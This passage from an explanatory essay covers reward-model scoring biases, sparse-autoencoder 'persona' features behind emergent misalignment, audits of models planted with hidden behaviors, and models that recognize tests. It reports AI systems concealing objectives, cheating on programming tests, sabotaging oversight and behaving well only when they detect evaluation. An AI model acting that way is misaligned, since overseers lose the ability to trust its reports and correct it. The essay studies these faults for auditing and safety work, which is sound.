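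Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar chose their words and neurons to demonstrate the method, not because they suspected a fault. Their results therefore show that a search can produce readable prototypes of text, but they don't show how often such prototypes would reveal a wrong concept.

### Scoring every one-token reply

Developers train a reward model on pairs of replies for which people have marked the better one. The model gives each reply a score r, and training usually adjusts the scores so that

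probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Brown and Young used the same formula for an agent's choices between objects. If A leads by 2 points, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers can then train a language model to write replies with high scores, so an error in the reward model can become an error in the language model.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. That is few enough to score every token, so the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one. Image methods can't search every possibility, because the number of possible 224 by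 224 pixel images has more than 362,000 digits. They can only make changes that raise the score, with no guarantee of finding the highest-scoring image.

Scoring every token also avoids the problem that Geirhos and colleagues proved, that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about the rest, because every token's score is known. But this is true only for one-token replies to one question. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are already about 16 billion two-token replies.

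The table shows results for two small reward models from the same developer.

| | Based on Gemma 2 | Based on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best token | "LOVE" (4.56) | "freedom" (3.36) |
| Other high scores | "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Average score | −5.28 | −6.78 |
| Typical lowest scores | Words for violence, slurs, "Hitler" | Fragments of computer code |
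| A group of people among the lowest | "blacks" (−9.25) | "homosexuals" (−11.31) |

The highest-scoring tokens look harmless, but the lowest-scoring ones revealed a problem. The Gemma-based model gave "blacks" almost the same score as "killers" (−9.31). In the Llama-based model, only one token scored lower than "homosexuals". "Blacks" and "homosexuals" are both about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token. Being odd answers to the question can't alone explain such low scores, because nearly every other token is an odd answer too.

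Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is the cause. If the names of these groups often appear in offensive replies that people rejected, a reward model can learn a spurious feature, treating the names themselves as evidence of a bad reply. The researchers could not confirm this because developers publish little about their training data.

Asking a reward model about the "worst" thing ever as well as the "greatest" helps to distinguish two explanations. If the model learned that a group is bad, the group's name should score highly as the worst thing ever, but if it learned to avoid the name, the name should score poorly for both questions. When the researchers searched for the two-token replies that the Gemma-based model scored lowest, "Jews" appeared in the results for both questions, which supports the second explanation. This is only one example, and the other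 token in each reply was a piece of code, which may also have lowered the score. But the approach is sound, because the second question separates two concepts that would give the same result on the first.

The researchers also compared the reward models with human choices from a website, where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. The table gives examples of these items.

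| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

On average, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking (Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order). The models agreed with people on roughly 65% of pairs and with each other on about 78%. The website's users don't represent the public, and they saw pictures and could look up more information, so we shouldn't expect the models to match them exactly. Even so, the differences are hard to dismiss, since one model ranked "Sports bra" first.

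Nine of the ten models came from the top 20 of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. As with image classifiers, a model could score well on the test and still have learned the wrong concept.

A complete list can also reveal spurious features that a single prototype, such as "LOVE" at the top of the list, would not show. In eight of the ten models, more common words tended to get higher scores for "greatest". Positive words are generally more common, but after the researchers accounted for that, the pattern remained in five models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst".

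For longer replies, the researchers had to search, using a method similar to the one that Thompson and colleagues extended. The Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "** LOVE **" a score of 9.05. Double asterisks mark bold type in many chat programs, so this reward model may have learned to favor formatting as well as content. Scoring the same ordinary replies with and without bold type would be an easy way to check. Other high-scoring replies contained emoji or were ungrammatical, as expected, because the search did not penalize unnatural text.

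Later work used such rankings to trace where a bias comes from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared words about agency (independence and achievement) with words about communion (connection to others). Early in training, reward models built on Llama favored agency and those built on Gemma favored communion, which fits the contrast between "freedom" and "love" in the table above. The difference shrank as the models learned from more human preferences. This suggests that some of what a reward model rewards comes from the language model it was built on rather than from the human preferences it was trained on.

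For one-token replies, the first premise holds exactly and the third holds well, since anyone who reads the lowest-scoring replies will notice the names of groups. The researchers did not have to name these words in advance, although earlier studies had found similar errors in hate-speech detectors. The second premise is less certain, because a reward model that gives a low score to a bare group name may treat the same name quite differently in a full sentence. Christian and colleagues found the fault before anyone had traced harm to it, and they did not test whether language models trained with these reward models treat the groups worse.

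### Sparse autoencoders

The activity in one layer of a language model is a long list of numbers, and each number usually takes part in representing several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. If a is the original list, the autoencoder looks for

a ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its activity, which is zero for most features. A common version chooses the directions and activities to minimize

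‖a − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first part penalizes errors in reproducing the original list, and the second penalizes activity. For example, suppose the list is (3, 4). Adding 3 times the direction (1, 0) to 4 times the direction (0, 1) reproduces the list exactly, with a total activity of 7. Taking 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) also reproduces it exactly, but with an activity of 5, so the second part favors this option.

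To find out what a feature represents, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages in which the feature is most active. They often use another language model to help label the feature. These passages have the same limits as the top-scoring photographs for a class.

### Features for villains and sarcasm

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

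The model was trained on narrow examples of bad car advice but learned something much broader. The examples fit many concepts, including "be wrong about cars" and "act like a villain", and did not distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the broader concept by comparing the model before and after this training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o.
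2. They recorded how much each feature's average activity rose on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activity of the original model, a technique called steering, and measured how often its answers became malicious. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. They read the passages that most activated those ten.

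The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that tell a model to play a character who ignores the model's rules. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Steering toward the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave much better. These steering results are stronger evidence than a prototype usually provides, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behavior change.

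In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. So the concept the models applied after the narrow training was probably one they had already learned from ordinary text.

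The work described so far began with a known fault, but one experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a feature can give an early warning. They trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The models showed mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

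In another case, they trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It too scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so an auditor who relied only on that test would have passed it. But it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests, and the feature was more active in this model as well.

The researchers had chosen the feature because it controlled a fault they could already measure. An auditor who didn't know about emergent misalignment would not know which of 2.1 million features to watch. To make the test harder, Wang and colleagues repeated the first comparison without the 44 questions, using only the training examples. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had risen most. A person could read the top passages for 100 features in a day and would probably notice the villains, but would still have to judge which features matter.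 The researchers did not find out how well steering would identify those features without questions designed for the known fault.

They also acknowledge that the case was easy in other ways. The misbehavior was common and obvious, and they could compare the model with a version from just before a brief period of training. This comparison filters out most of the normal features, as did the network comparison that helped people find planted triggers in image classifiers, but it isn't possible for someone who has only the finished model.

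### Audits of models with planted behaviors

An alignment audit is an organized search for hidden or deceptive goals in a model. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides the techniques into searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its internal activity. Researchers test these techniques by planting a behavior in a model and having someone who doesn't know what it is try to identify it.

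In the best-known audit of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. It contrasts this with a study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. These studies are encouraging for tools that look inside a model, but each covers only one kind of planted behavior, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer.

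Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start fresh each time. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Of each four, two learned the behavior from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. The researchers used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model freely and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

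| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
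| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read internal activity did worse than the best tools that only produced text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model. Five internal tools averaged 46.9% success on the easiest document-trained models, compared with 40.2% for questioning alone. On the models trained more strongly against confession, they lowered success by three to four points.

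One planted behavior was skepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of the model, the agent identified this behavior in one of 16 attempts by questioning alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. A prototype should work this way, with a suspicious feature leading to a test that confirms the suspicion. But another internal tool, which describes the model's activity in words, led to 14 successes, and two of the text-based tools led to 15 each.

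Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The third premise failed here because the agent did not turn a visible clue into the right hypothesis. Similarly, people who saw a text tag in heatmaps still gave the faulty dog classifier a middling rating.

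Some tools also created false alarms. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on them. Agents that read the summaries of standard tests asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own, and half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior.

These numbers may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. The agent knew that each model had a planted behavior, which no real auditor can assume. But the agent was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviors. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on questioning alone by more than 2.1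 points. Continuing plain text worked best on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because those models tended to reproduce the documents. A fault that came from ordinary training might leave no such text to reproduce.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) points to a limit of questioning. An AI agent audited medical language models with planted biases. Without internal tools, its success at finding a bias closely tracked how often the model mentioned the bias in its own text (a rank correlation of 0.79). Questioning therefore works best on models that often mention their biases. Internal tools would be most useful for the others, but Sheshadri and colleagues found them least helpful on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

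### Concepts that depend on context

In *AuditBench*, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Sparse autoencoders and the other internal tools failed completely on this behavior. The autoencoder tool recorded the model's activity on 50 general questions. If none of them mentions Anthropic, there is no reason to expect the features behind the favoritism to be active. Like a test set, this kind of internal probe can miss behavior that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

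A single prototype would have trouble with this behavior too, because the most positive reply looks the same whether the model praises everyone or only some people. The fault is in the combination of a particular user and a particular reply, so a search would have to vary both and compare the results. SemanticLens reports a smaller version of this problem for the class "ox", where a palm tree, a cart and a person were nearly harmless alone but not together.

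The tool that worked had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Such a user is a kind of prototype, a generated input that represents what the model learned to expect, and nobody had to suspect beforehand that Anthropic was relevant. It is a typical input, which in this case was more useful than the highest-scoring one.

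### Models that recognize tests

Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently when tested. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of prompts. If it can't recognize tests, 200 test prompts will produce at least one bad answer about 98% of the time. If it recognizes 90% of them as tests and behaves well on those, only 20 prompts remain that could reveal the fault, and the chance falls to 33%. If it recognizes every test prompt, adding more won't reveal the fault.

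*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety report for its latest models, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, which already did so often, sometimes without mentioning it. The two models got similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that because such tests become more misleading over time, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. This conclusion is a judgment rather than a measurement, but equal scores don't imply equal behavior if one model recognizes more of the tests.

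This is a reason for developers to want probes that don't depend on how a model behaves when questioned. Comparing features before and after training comes closest, since the toxic persona feature became more active in models whose answers still looked fine. Prompts found by search seem less promising, because a prompt full of code fragments looks nothing like an ordinary request, and a model that recognizes tests would probably recognize this one.

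Developers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Tian Tian Hua and colleagues (2025), who steered a model's internal activity so that it behaved more as it would in ordinary use. Developers could then repeat the usual tests on the steered model. But steering can cause faults as well as reveal them, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* showed, so a bad answer from a steered model is a reason to check whether the original model behaves the same way.
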